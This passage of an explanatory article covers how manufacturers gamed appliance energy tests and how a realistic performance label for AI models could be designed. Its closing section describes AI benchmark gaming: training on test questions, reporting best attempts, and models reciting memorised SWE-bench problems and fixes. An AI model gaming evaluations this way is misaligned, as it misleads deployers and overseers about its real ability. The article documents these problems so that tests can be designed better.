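In one simple version, the Commission would raise a manufacturer's official average to offset any growth in its gap. If a company's cars officially averaged 100 g/km and its gap rose from 18% to 25%, it would count them as 106 g/km (100 × 1.25 ÷ 1.18). The company would then gain nothing from lowering its official figure unless its cars also burned less fuel on the road. However, a manufacturer whose gap rose from 9% to 12% would face an adjustment, while one whose gap stayed at 26% would not. Buyers would still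 need to see each brand's gap to know which official figures to trust.

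## How were appliance energy labels gamed, and what exposed it?

Some appliance makers improved their official figures by telling laboratories to remove parts before testing, or by adding functions that save energy mainly when nobody is using the product. An EU-funded project exposed these practices by repeating the official tests with one condition slightly changed. Labels also failed in other ways. A court struck down the EU's vacuum cleaner label because the test used empty machines, and US investigators obtained Energy Star certificates for nonexistent products.

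### From kilowatt-hours to a letter

A product's class on an EU energy label depends on its energy efficiency index. The manufacturer measures the product's consumption in a standard laboratory test, divides it by a reference value for a product of the same kind and size, and multiplies by 100. A lower index is better, and each class covers a range of values. Manufacturers declare their own results, and national market surveillance authorities check some products afterwards.

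The EU's 2014 rules for electric ovens set a reference value of 0.55 kWh plus 0.0042 kWh per litre of volume, and an oven's efficiency index is its energy use as a percentage of that value. A 71-litre oven has a reference value of 0.848 kWh. If it uses 0.71 kWh to heat the test load, its index is about 84, which puts it in class A (82 to 107), just outside A+ (62 to 82). The manufacturer could reach A+ by cutting consumption by a little over 2%, and a 20% cut would earn the same class. About five litres of extra measured volume would also be enough, because a larger oven has a higher reference value.

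Manufacturers have good reason to design products that just qualify for a better energy class. In a 2024 survey cited in the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026), 75% of people said the label directly influenced which appliances they bought. Subsidies can add to the reward, because governments that offer them must target the two highest classes that contain a significant number of products, or classes above those, according to the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

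### Why A+++ became B or C

The scale originally stopped at A. As products improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ instead of making A harder to reach. Meanwhile, minimum standards removed the least efficient products from sale, and from 2012 an ordinary new fridge had to be at least A+. A buyer could easily mistake A+ for a good grade when it was the lowest on the market.

In March 2021, shops switched to a new A to G scale for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions, and lamps followed in September. A product rated A+++ on the old scale could become a B or C without any change to the product. The European Commission says the old and new labels are rarely comparable, because the test and calculation methods often changed along with the scale.

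The 2017 law behind the change requires the Commission to leave class A empty when it introduces a new scale. The Commission must consider another rescaling once 30% of units sold are in class A, or 50% are in A and B. Its database covers about two million models, but manufacturers don't have to report sales, so the Commission needs other data to tell when sales reach those thresholds.

Rescaling is also slow. The labels revised in 2019 took four to five years each, and as of June 2026 eight older ones, including those for ovens and air conditioners, had still not been rescaled, although their legal deadlines had passed. Leading AI models can reach the top of a benchmark's scale much faster than that, so a graded AI label would need a quicker way to revise its classes.

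### Eighteen suspicious cases

The Volkswagen scandal raised the question of whether appliance makers cheated too. From 2018 to 2021, the EU funded a project called ANTICSS (Anti-Circumvention of Standards for better market Surveillance) to find out. It had 19 partners in eight countries, including test laboratories and market surveillance authorities. The results are in the final report, *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* (2021), by Oeko-Institut, the German research institute that coordinated the project.

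The researchers asked 278 experts from industry, laboratories, authorities, and consumer and environmental groups about suspicious products, and 38 organisations replied, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary in CORDIS, the EU's research database. The researchers collected 39 cases and dropped 21 that were duplicates, ordinary breaches of the rules or no breach at all. The remaining 18 covered eight product groups, and the project tested three models from each, 24 in total.

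Six of the 24 models showed some form of circumvention. The researchers classed one as a clear case and five as borderline. They had chosen models that informants had named or that had a suspicious feature, and favoured those in high efficiency classes, where they expected manufacturers to be under the most pressure. The results therefore don't show that a quarter of appliances on sale cheat.

### A dishwasher with two sets of instructions

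The clear case of gaming involved a dishwasher. The official test standard required laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions, which can be necessary for safety or repeatable results. This manufacturer gave laboratories instructions that its customers never received, including removing the third rack and splitting the cutlery basket in two.

With these changes, the dishwasher held 16 place settings, as the manufacturer declared. As delivered, it held 12. Each cycle used about the same amount of energy and water in both tests, so the machine as delivered used 29% more energy and 34% more water per place setting. A household that uses 48 place settings a week would need four cycles instead of three. The machine kept its A+++ rating in both tests, but the label also states the capacity, which buyers compare.

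### Savings that customers rarely see

**Washing machines.** The official test used a full load and a half load, which for one machine meant 10 kg and 5 kg. The researchers tried other weights in the same 60°C programme:

| Load | Energy per wash (kWh) |
|---|---|
| 3 kg | 0.67 |
| 4 kg | 0.63 |
| 5 kg (official half load) | 0.55 |
| 6 kg | 0.95 |
| 6.5 kg | 0.92 |
| 8 kg | 0.88 |
| 10 kg (official full load) | 0.81 |

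This machine used more energy for a 6 kg load than for a 10 kg load, although a heavier load should normally need more. Adding one kilogram to the half load raised consumption by 73%.

The researchers considered two explanations. The machine might work best at around 5 kg and 10 kg, which would also benefit customers who wash those amounts, or it might have a sensor that detects the exact weights used in the test. The gradual fall from 6 kg to 10 kg fits the first explanation better, though a few tests very close to the official weights would have been more conclusive. The project classed the machine as borderline. An AI load profile with only two input lengths would encourage the same kind of tuning.

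Before measuring an oven's volume, laboratories had to remove any parts that were inessential according to the user manual. One manual included a yoghurt recipe that called for an empty oven, so the laboratory took out the shelf guides and measured 71 litres, compared with 62 with the guides in place. The oven's energy efficiency index was 83.5 in the official test and 87.7 with the smaller volume, both within class A. The project classed two ovens as borderline because of this practice.

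A third oven was borderline because of its eco mode. In the official test, the laboratory measures the energy needed to heat a wet brick, which stands in for a piece of beef. It then removes the brick and measures the temperature of the empty oven. Set to 190°C, this oven stayed near that temperature for only about 20 of the 54 minutes it took to heat the brick, then cooled to 89°C. When the laboratory opened the door to remove the brick, the oven heated up again and held its temperature for the second measurement. The eco mode did save energy in heating the brick, and the researchers assumed that the oven behaves the same way in kitchens. However, it would not hold 190°C for a cake that needs that temperature for a full hour.

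**Refrigerators.** One fridge had a display with a clock that came on when someone opened the door and went off after 24 hours without an opening. The display stayed off during the official test because nobody opens the door. In a home, it would be on almost every day, drawing 2.1 watts. The researchers assumed that a household is away 20 days a year and added the display's consumption for the other 345 days, about 17 kWh. That raised the annual total from 169 to 186 kWh and lowered the fridge's rating from A+++ to A++.

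The official test video for televisions cuts to a new picture every few seconds. One television dimmed its screen in response, and its power fell from about 95 watts to 85 within 100 seconds. The manufacturer said the function also works on other fast-changing pictures, such as sport. The test laboratory believed that broadcasts never change that fast, but the project couldn't prove it.

The researchers cleared this television because the manufacturer had not used the lower figure. It had declared 110 watts and class A, although the measured 85 watts would have earned an A+. The manufacturer said the difference was a safety margin, since individual sets vary and inspectors might test one that used more power.

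### Cheating, loopholes and unrealistic tests

ANTICSS defined circumvention as designing a product, or writing test instructions, so that the product behaves differently specifically in the test and gets a better result. The product might detect the test automatically. The manufacturer might choose special settings for the test or have laboratory staff alter the product by hand, as with the dishwasher. It might also program the product to perform well at first and get worse soon after the customer starts using it.

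The project used a separate term, "jeopardy effects", for exploited loopholes, where the favourable behaviour can also occur in ordinary use, but only rarely or in theory. The yoghurt recipe is an example, because a customer could follow it.

A test can also be unrepresentative without anyone exploiting it. *Circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling regulation and standards* explains that laboratories need standard dust, laundry and dishes to get consistent results, even though no home matches them exactly. If a product does worse at home for that reason alone, its manufacturer has not cheated.

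A fridge could fall into any of these categories. A test without door openings is unrepresentative for every fridge. A display that switches off only when the door stays shut takes advantage of that test, while one that detected the laboratory and switched off would be circumvention. The boundary is hard to draw in practice because it can depend on what the designers intended, and ANTICSS left open whether intent should matter in law.

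### Changing one condition at a time

Repeating the official test would have helped as little as it did with Volkswagen's diesels. The ANTICSS researchers instead kept the official procedure but slightly changed the one condition they suspected manufacturers were exploiting, such as the weight of the laundry or the position of the shelf guides. If the result changed far more than the new condition could explain, they looked for a cause.

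The researchers counted a change as large if it exceeded the margin that inspectors already allow between declared and measured values, which was 10% for a fridge's energy consumption. The display raised consumption by 10.3%, just over the margin, but the increase would have been below 10% if the researchers had assumed that people were away on holiday for a month and a half instead of 20 days.

Making a small change to one test condition is better for catching cheats than making the test more realistic, though it may leave the test as unrealistic as before. Graulich and colleagues contrast this method with a new test video for televisions from the organisation CLASP, which better reflects normal programmes. A realistic video gives buyers a more useful figure, but it differs from the official video in many ways, so a changed result is weaker evidence of cheating.

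ANTICSS did not check whether its modified tests gave the same results when repeated, so the tests could raise suspicion but not prove a breach. Some of the experts thought inspectors could legally use a modified test only to question the manufacturer, while others thought a court could consider it as evidence. One partner, the Dutch laboratory Re/gent, built a tool that picks random test conditions for fridges, which makes it harder for manufacturers to prepare for them.

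The researchers also varied the surrounding conditions for washing machines and tumble dryers to check whether hidden sensors were detecting that the machines were in a laboratory. They found no sign of this, and they did not prove automatic test detection in any of the 24 models.

The project estimated that the practices it found could waste between 395 and 1,754 terajoules of primary energy a year, or about 110 to 490 gigawatt-hours. If every product with the relevant features behaved this way, the loss would be 5,982 terajoules a year. These estimates are weak because televisions account for 39% to 50% of the more realistic range and two thirds of the highest figure, even though the project cleared the only television it found with the dimming function.

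### Certificates for products that did not exist

In the United States, cheats could get an Energy Star label, the government's mark for efficient products, without clever engineering, because in 2010 the programme still relied mainly on self-certification. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four companies and applied for certification of 20 fictitious products. The programme certified 15, rejected two and didn't respond about the other three.

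The certified products included a petrol-powered alarm clock and an "air cleaner" made of a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Two real companies asked to buy products from the fictitious firms because the firms were listed as Energy Star partners.

GAO tested the application process, not products in shops, so its results don't show how many genuine Energy Star products fell short. Officials said the label was protected by tests of products already on sale and by manufacturers checking each other's products. But within weeks, EPA ended automatic approval and began requiring laboratory reports. From 2011, independent certification bodies had to approve each product based on tests by a recognised laboratory. They also retest a sample of certified products every year.

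Third-party certification makes it much harder to invent a result. But it would not have caught the ANTICSS dishwasher, because an independent laboratory would have followed the manufacturer's instructions and counted the same 16 place settings.

### Vacuum cleaners tested without dust

In 2014, the EU introduced an energy label for vacuum cleaners based on tests with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, objected that this favoured its competitors, because cleaners with bags perform worse as the bag fills. It also argued that the test gave manufacturers no incentive to prevent that loss of suction.

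The Commission replied that, according to studies by the European standards body Cenelec, only a test with an empty container gave results comparable across laboratories. The dispute was therefore about whether to favor a test that reflected real use or one that gave repeatable results. In 2015, the EU's General Court sided with the Commission. According to its press release, *Dyson's action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling* (2015), Dyson had failed to show that a more reliable, accurate and reproducible test existed.

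On appeal in 2017, the Court of Justice sent the case back. The directive behind the label was meant to give buyers information about consumption "during use", which the court read as meaning actual conditions of use. The test therefore had to be run with the container filled to some level, and its results had to be scientifically valid and accurate.

In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the General Court found that the empty-container test failed the first condition, so the court did not need to consider the second. If no valid test with dust existed, the Commission could have asked legislators to change the directive, but it could not ignore the requirement. The court annulled the whole regulation because all the information on the label depended on the test method.

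Dyson then claimed €176.1 million in damages. The General Court rejected the claim in *Energy consumption of cyclonic bagless vacuum cleaners* (2021). It held that the Commission's breach of the law was not serious enough to require compensation, because the Commission had legitimate doubts about the accuracy of the dust-loaded test. An adviser to the Court of Justice disagreed, but the court dismissed Dyson's appeal in *Energy labelling of vacuum cleaners* (2024).

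The EU still had no energy label for vacuum cleaners in June 2026, more than seven years after the annulment. The draft rules for a more representative label require tests with a partly filled container. An explanatory memo published by NVE (2023), Norway's energy regulator, describes the results as relatively close to those of the existing tests. A small average difference could still mask a larger one between bagged and bagless machines, which was Dyson's complaint. A law on AI disclosure that required "realistic" tests would need to specify how much repeatability to give up for realism, or a court might have to decide.

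### Which recommendations became law

The EU had begun to ban circumvention before ANTICSS finished. The article *Circumvention and software updates* in its 2019 rules for electronic displays prohibits products that detect a test and automatically change their performance. Rules for dishwashers and several other products contain the same ban. These bans did not cover the ANTICSS dishwasher, because laboratory staff altered it by hand.

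Under the 2019 article, a software update also must not worsen a display's declared figures unless the user agrees beforehand, and refusing an update must not change the display's performance. A similar rule for AI would require a host to repeat the declared test whenever it updated a model.

ANTICSS recommended widening the legal definition of circumvention and limiting special instructions for laboratories. Both measures appear in Article 40 of the Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation, which the European Union (2024) adopted three years later. The article bans products that detect a test, are preset to perform differently during one, or are designed to get worse soon after the customer starts using them. It also bans test instructions that call for altering a product to get a better result.

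However, these bans apply only to products for which the Commission has adopted detailed rules under the new regulation, and in June 2026 it described this process as "still in a very early phase". Until it adopts such rules for dishwashers, Article 40 will not stop a manufacturer from repeating the trick with the racks. The Commission also proposed changes to the separate energy-labelling law in June, but its list of key measures does not include a wider definition of circumvention.

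The ANTICSS project also called for modified tests to be added to the official standards, so that inspectors could rely on them in enforcement. The 2024 regulation's article on testing does not provide for this. It requires "reliable, accurate and reproducible methods", and ANTICSS had not shown that its modified tests were reproducible. The project's recommendation to search regularly for loopholes had a more immediate effect on ovens, as the standards body used ANTICSS findings when it revised how laboratories measure oven volume.

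## What would a test under realistic load measure?

A test under realistic load would measure how often a product does a stated job correctly, how consistently it does so, how long it takes when many people are using it, and what each finished job costs. The MLPerf benchmarks already measure speed under heavy traffic, and government institutes have published advice on measuring accuracy. A label for deployers would need both speed and accuracy, and all its figures would have to come from the same runs. Otherwise a developer could measure accuracy with the model reasoning at length and speed with it hardly reasoning.

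### Choosing the job

A tester could measure a general ability, such as finding facts in long documents, or performance on a specific job, such as summarising injury claims. A result for a general ability is useful to more buyers, but a result for a specific job is a better guide for buyers who do that job.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a method for organisations that want the specific kind of test. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026) describes four stages for turning an organisation's own objectives into a custom assessment. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the method as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". Public comments closed on 6 October 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The framework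 could help the hypothetical insurer plan its own trial, but two insurers that followed it would probably build different tests and so could not compare their results.

A label should be based on a task that is relevant to many buyers but narrow enough to test. One candidate is answering questions about long case files, which would interest insurers, law firms and hospitals.

### Describing the load

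The tester can take tasks from real work or invent them. Real files contain the duplicates, bad scans and contradictions that cause errors, but they also contain private medical details, so the tester may be unable to publish even a sample. Invented files avoid the privacy problem and are easier to score because the person who wrote them knows the answers, but they are usually tidier than real ones.

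Input lengths should match actual use, which can differ a lot from a typical first request. NVIDIA (2026), which makes most of the chips in question, charts 230 agent sessions from the speed benchmark MLPerf Endpoints. The median input grew from about 30,000 tokens at the model's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th, so a test that sampled only first requests would miss most of the load.

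The tester also has to decide whether simulated users wait for an answer before sending their next request. If they do, a slow system receives less work. For example, 200 adjusters who never pause send 20 requests a second when answers take 10 seconds, but only five a second when answers take 40. That is realistic for a fixed group of employees, but visitors to a public website keep arriving however slow it is, so unanswered requests pile up. *LLM Benchmarking Methodology* (2026), a working document for internet engineers and not an adopted standard, requires test software to be able to send requests on a schedule that doesn't depend on response times.

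### MLPerf's server test

The industry consortium MLCommons has tested computers in this second way since 2019. In the server scenario of its MLPerf Inference benchmark, a program sends requests at random moments. The arrivals follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when many people act independently. If requests average two a second, about one second in nineteen will bring five or more, and a system that can handle only two a second will soon have a queue. The system's score is the highest average rate at which it still answers nearly all requests within a time limit.

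The design paper, *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), allowed 1% of image requests and 3% of translation requests to miss limits of between 15 and 250 milliseconds. Language models needed different limits because they produce an answer gradually. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* lists the 2024 limits for one Llama model as two seconds to the first token and 200 milliseconds for each later token.

Several of the original rules would suit an AI label. Submitters had to run the server test five times and report the worst result. Almost every system had to stay within 1% of the reference model's accuracy, so nobody could gain speed by compressing the model until it made more mistakes. The rules also banned optimisations that work only because the test's traffic is predictable.

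Random arrivals and a time limit can reduce output considerably. NVIDIA reports that in the April 2026 round, version 6.0, its systems running the model DeepSeek-R1 produced 2,494,310 tokens a second when all requests were available at the start. They produced 1,555,110 in the server scenario, 38% fewer, and 250,634 in an "interactive" scenario, which requires faster responses. The systems may have differed in size between scenarios, so load may not explain the whole difference.

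MLCommons released the latest round, version 6.1, on 16 September 2026, adding tests of agents and of systems that look up documents before answering (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS*). HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD chips came first on DeepSeek-R1 in the server scenario, while NVIDIA had entered systems with up to 288. Totals like these give little indication of the speed one adjuster would get.

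The insurer can use MLPerf to learn which hardware runs a known model quickly, but not whether the model reads claim files well. To measure that, the tester has to score the model's answers to realistic tasks, which requires more decisions about the product and the scoring.

### Fixing the configuration

A developer could test a product at its best settings, at its default settings or at the settings customers use most. The best settings show what the product can do. Default settings are the fairest choice for a label, because most customers probably keep them, as most Claude Code users did when Anthropic lowered the tool's reasoning effort. A developer that thinks the default results understate what its product can do could also publish results at a higher setting, along with the longer waits and higher costs.

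*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most detailed advice on this step. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The document recommends test conditions as close to actual use as is practical. Evaluators should always score every model's answers by the same criteria, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. Some models do badly with a prompt that suits others.

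Adjusting prompts to a model risks fitting them to the test. The document therefore advises evaluators to tune on one set of tasks and report results from another, and suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning. A developer that followed this split and kept 200 tasks for the final test would need about 800 in total. However, the document adds that the number of tuning tasks matters more than the percentage.

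The network built on a NIST draft that covers similar ground for a wider audience. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft, AI 800-2, which gives voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST published the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The network's document still cited the draft in July, and no final version appears to have been published.

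The tester must also state where delay is measured. *Performance Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems* (Gaikwad, 2026), a working draft by an independent researcher, explains that a delay measured at the customer's computer includes the network, security checks and any queue on the way. A delay measured at the model's server leaves most of that out. For a deployer, the customer's computer is the right place to measure it.

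If a host stores its answers and returns them when a question is repeated, five runs of the same task will look fast and perfectly consistent, but only the first will test the model. MLPerf's 2019 rules banned stored answers, partly because a large system could hold the whole test set. Banning all reuse would be unrealistic for claim files, since several adjusters may open the same file and a host can save time by keeping what the model computed when it first read the file. The tester could allow this kind of reuse but space out the five runs, because otherwise the last four would skip most of the reading time.

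### Choosing the measures

A test needs a way to decide whether each answer is correct. A program can compare a date with the answer key. A person can judge a summary, but this is slow and somewhat expensive. Another AI model can judge summaries cheaply, though the International Network advises evaluators to check its judgments against human judgments on a representative sample.

**Success.** Average success is the share of all runs that are correct, which is what matters when an adjuster asks a question once. All-runs success suits work that nobody checks each time:

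all-runs success = tasks correct on all k runs ÷ total tasks

The label has to state k, the number of runs, because the figure can only stay the same or fall as k rises. For programming, a tester might instead count the tasks a system completes at least once, if automated tests can identify the working solution. In its comment on AI 800-2, Princeton University asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective, because accuracy alone is not enough.

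**Input length.** If S(L) is the average success at length L and t is the threshold, then:

effective context length = the longest tested L for which S is at least t at L and at every shorter tested length

The condition about shorter lengths stops a developer from using one lucky result to claim a long window when the score dropped at a shorter length. A cautious tester could also require the lower end of the margin of error to clear the threshold.

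**Response time.** NVIDIA gives the formula for a single request:

response time = time to first token + time to generate the rest

To summarise N requests, the tester sorts their response times from fastest to slowest. The 50th percentile, or median, is the time at position 0.50 × N, and the 99th percentile is the time at position 0.99 × N, with fractional positions rounded up. If 200 simultaneous users send 1,000 requests in total, the 99th percentile is the 990th fastest response time. An adjuster who sends 100 requests a day will wait at least that long about once a day.

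Average response times are less useful because they may not match any user's actual wait. If 98 answers take 10 seconds and two take five minutes, the average is 15.8 seconds.

*LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a companion to the methodology draft, lists the treatment of failed and cut-off responses as an open issue. If a label's response-time percentiles leave out failures, a host that rejects a tenth of its requests when busy can look better on the label because it answers the rest quickly. Counting each failure as slower than every completed answer removes that advantage.

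**Cost.** The simplest measure charges failed runs to the successful ones:

cost per completed task = total price of all runs ÷ number of correct runs

A product that charges $1.05 a run and succeeds 90% of the time costs $1.17 per completed task, not counting the staff who check and correct its work. Suppose an adjuster spends $5 worth of time checking each answer and $30 redoing each wrong one. The total is then $1.05 + $5 + (0.10 × $30) = $9.05 per task. A rival that charges $2.10 a run and succeeds 95% of the time costs $2.21 per completed task, almost twice as much, but its total with staff time is lower, at $2.10 + $5 + (0.05 × $30) = $8.60. A label can include only the cost without staff time, since wages and checking times differ between deployers, so deployers should add their own staff costs before they compare products.

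### Why repeats do not count as new tasks

Suppose a product gets 90% of 200 tasks right, with one run each. If the tasks are a random sample of the job, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 0.042

The product's success rate on the job as a whole is therefore probably between about 86% and 94%. Halving this margin of error takes four times as many tasks.

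A developer who ran each of the 200 tasks five times would be wrong to put n = 1,000 into the formula and report a margin of 1.9 points. The extra runs show more precisely how the product does on those 200 tasks, but they provide no information about tasks the tester didn't pick. If the product fails the same 20 tasks every time, the 800 extra runs add no information at all.

Usually the extra runs help a little. For the earlier example of a system that averages 90% by always succeeding on 80% of tasks and having an even chance on the rest, the margins would be:

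| Design | Total runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run each | 200 | ±4.2 points |
| 200 tasks, five runs each | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 200 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | ±2.8 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one run each | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |

A tester can get the right margin from repeated runs by calculating the success rate on each task, taking the standard deviation of those 200 rates, dividing it by √200 and multiplying by 1.96. Even this margin is too narrow if the tasks overlap. If 200 questions are about only 20 claim files, one illegible file could spoil ten answers, so the questions are not independent tasks.

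AI 800-3, a final report that NIST published in February 2026, makes this distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. For the product in the table, five runs give a margin of 1.4 points on benchmark accuracy but 3.1 on generalized accuracy. Deployers need generalized accuracy because none of them will ask exactly the test's questions.

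The report also shows that the value of repeating questions depends on the task. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, results on the table questions varied less from run to run but more from question to question. A tester would therefore gain more from repeating the logic questions, and more from adding new table questions.

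NIST recommends considering a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the performance of each AI model. It tried this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks and got narrower margins of error in many cases. But the method requires more assumptions, and a small deployer could not easily check the calculations. The simpler calculation is probably better for a public label, even though its margin of error is slightly wider.

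Slow responses need far larger samples than accuracy does. MLPerf's designers wanted 99% confidence that the 99th percentile was right to within a twentieth of a percentage point:

requests = 2.576² × 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 262,700

At OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra, sending that many requests of 100,000 tokens would cost about $263,000. A label could instead use a less extreme percentile. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) uses the 99.9th percentile for safety-critical driving tasks and the 90th for a language model. A label could also print a rough estimate of the 99th percentile. With 1,000 responses, the true value probably lies between the fourth and seventeenth slowest.

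### A fictional label

Suppose a developer advertises a case-file assistant with a context window of one million tokens. A tester writes 200 questions, each about a different file, and prepares every file at three lengths by adding more of the same claimant's records. The product answers each question five times at each length with 10 simultaneous users, and five more times with 200, for a total of 6,000 runs. An answer counts as correct only if it arrives within five minutes.

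**Questions about long case files. Default settings, developer's own service, tested November 2026.**

| Users | Tokens in file | Average success | Correct on all five runs | Median response | 99th percentile | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 96% | 90% | 6 s | 15 s | $0.16 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 90% | 81% | 14 s | 40 s | $1.17 |
| 10 | 600,000 | 74% | 55% | 50 s | 140 s | $16.28 |
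| 200 | 10,000 | 96% | 90% | 9 s | 35 s | $0.16 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 89% | 79% | 30 s | 130 s | $1.18 |
| 200 | 600,000 | 66% | 35% | 180 s | Over 300 s | $18.26 |

**Margin on average success: about 2 points at 10,000 tokens, 3 at 100,000 and 5 at 600,000.**

With a threshold of 85%, the effective context length is 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the advertised window. The insurer could use the product for most of its files but should hesitate over the longest, especially on a busy morning. The model is no less accurate on those files with 200 users than with 10, but 80 of the 740 answers that would have been correct arrive too late under the heavier load. The one-point drop at 100,000 tokens is too small to mean much.

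Reading the files would cost about $26,200 at GPT-6 Astra's prices, including $24,000 for the 600,000-token files. OpenAI's half-price batch service would be unsuitable because it doesn't respond at the speed customers get. A tester with less money could save $14,400 by running the 600,000-token files twice instead of five times, but would have to report success on both runs instead of all five.

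The label would also need an expiry date. StorageReview reports that NVIDIA raised one system's output on DeepSeek-R1 by up to 2.7 times in about six months through software alone. Similar software gains at a host could make every response time on the label obsolete without any change to the model. The International Network recommends recording the model version, the provider and all the settings with each result, which would let a deployer see when a label no longer describes the product on sale.

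### Do deployers' uses differ too much?

The main objection to a standard test is that no one figure can serve deployers who use the same product in different ways. As an argument against a single figure, it is correct. Imagine a rival to the fictional assistant that scores 92% on short files, 90% on medium ones and 86% on the longest:

| Mix of short, medium and long files | Fictional assistant | Rival |
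|---|---|---|
| Motor insurer: 60%, 30%, 10% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Injury insurer: 10%, 30%, 60% | 81.0% | 87.8% |

Whoever sets the official test mix decides which product scores higher. One of the two insurers would then rely on an accurate label and buy the product that is worse for its own work.

Publishing results for several standard profiles would fix this example. A label might have one profile for short questions, one for long documents and one for agents, much as the US fuel-economy label draws on five driving tests. MLPerf's designers based their original four scenarios on a survey of customers and vendors. Profiles keep products comparable, and a buyer only has to find the one closest to their own use. However, someone still has to define each profile's tasks and pass marks. Gaikwad's draft names two kinds of workload, a chatbot and a multi-step workflow with tools, but deliberately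 leaves those details out.

Developers would also want to choose which profile to advertise. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each emphasised different models, scenarios and system sizes after the April round, so their claims were only partly comparable. The label would therefore have to show every profile, including those where the product did badly.

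A published curve gives more detail than a few profiles. MLCommons began publishing such curves with MLPerf Endpoints, which it demonstrated in March 2026 and released as version 1.0 in November. The tester sends requests over the internet to any service and keeps a fixed number in progress, then repeats the test with different numbers. *MLPerf Endpoints* lets buyers select the part of the curve that matches their own traffic.

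Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) shows how much a measurement at a single load level can leave out. With five simultaneous requests, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system gave each user 160.9 tokens a second, and 90% of users saw the first token within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests, the system's total output was 61 times as high, but each user got only 31.9 tokens a second, and 90% saw the first token within 9.2 seconds. A salesperson would quote the total, which doesn't show the wait an adjuster would notice.

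The curve shows only tested loads. Nutanix, a software company, reports that submitters must supply at least seven points. It quotes MLCommons co-founder David Kanter, who says the consortium does not draw a smooth line between them because doing so could misstate performance by 20% to 30%. MLCommons (2026) explains that a system can run out of memory between two points that both look fine.

Its rules let submitters retune the system for every point, so the curve shows the best configuration for each level of traffic. A deployer whose traffic rises from 10 users at 8 a.m. to 200 at 10 a.m. would get those results only if the host retuned its machines during those two hours. An AI label should instead use one configuration for the whole curve, or disclose that the host adjusts it automatically.

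Curves also work only for conditions that have a natural order, such as the number of users or tokens. Questions like "When was the operation?" and "Did the two surgeons disagree?" have no such order. A label could include a curve for each kind of task, but that would again require standard profiles. The two remedies work best together, with a small number of profiles, each tested at several lengths and levels of traffic.

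Publishing a curve won't stop companies from advertising its peak. In July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave announced that it led an earlier version of the benchmark with 441,740 tokens a second. The system was handling 16,384 requests at once, so each received about 27 tokens a second, and one user in twenty waited more than 5.77 seconds for the first token. CoreWeave gave these conditions in a footnote, where a careful buyer could find them.

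The remaining option is a tool that lets deployers enter their own conditions. It could be a calculator that reweights published results, as in the table of the two insurers. This would cost almost nothing and would have led each insurer to the better product. It works for average success because each answer is right or wrong regardless of the other files in the mix. Response times do depend on the mix, since a short request can get stuck behind a long one. An insurer with ten-page files might get answers much more slowly than the label's top row indicates if its own injury department, or another customer of the same host, is sending 600,000-token files at the same time.

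To find out, the deployer would have to run a live test. Free software makes it easy to generate the traffic. NVIDIA's *Arrival Patterns* describes a tool that sends requests at a chosen rate, evenly spaced, at random or in bursts. The deployer still has to supply the tasks and the correct answers, which a small insurer may not be able to afford for every product on the market. With a standard label, the insurer could first rule out most products, then write 200 questions for the two or three that remain.

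## How could developers game such a test, and who could check them?

A developer could raise its score by training a model on the test questions, publishing only the best of many attempts, or testing a version that customers can't get. All of these have happened on AI benchmarks, though not always deliberately. Keeping the questions secret and testing through ordinary customer accounts would prevent much of this. But nobody is well placed to do all the checking. The developer has the best access to the model but also the most to gain from a high score, and deployers see how the product really performs only after buying it.

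### Questions the model has already seen

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. If that text includes test questions or answers, a model can score well partly by remembering them. This problem is known as contamination, and it can happen without the developer knowing.

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that engineers had checked for faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. The problems come from open-source projects, and many developers train models on those projects' code. To check whether models had seen the problems in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each one. All three reproduced details of some problems or their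 solutions. Given only the identification number of one problem, Gemini 3 Flash recited the description and the exact fix.

Faults in the benchmark made such memorization more useful. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some of the automatic tests required a function name missing from the problem description, so correct code failed unless it happened to use the same name. A model that had seen the original solution could reproduce that name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned an unstated requirement that it had apparently learned from the project's release notes.

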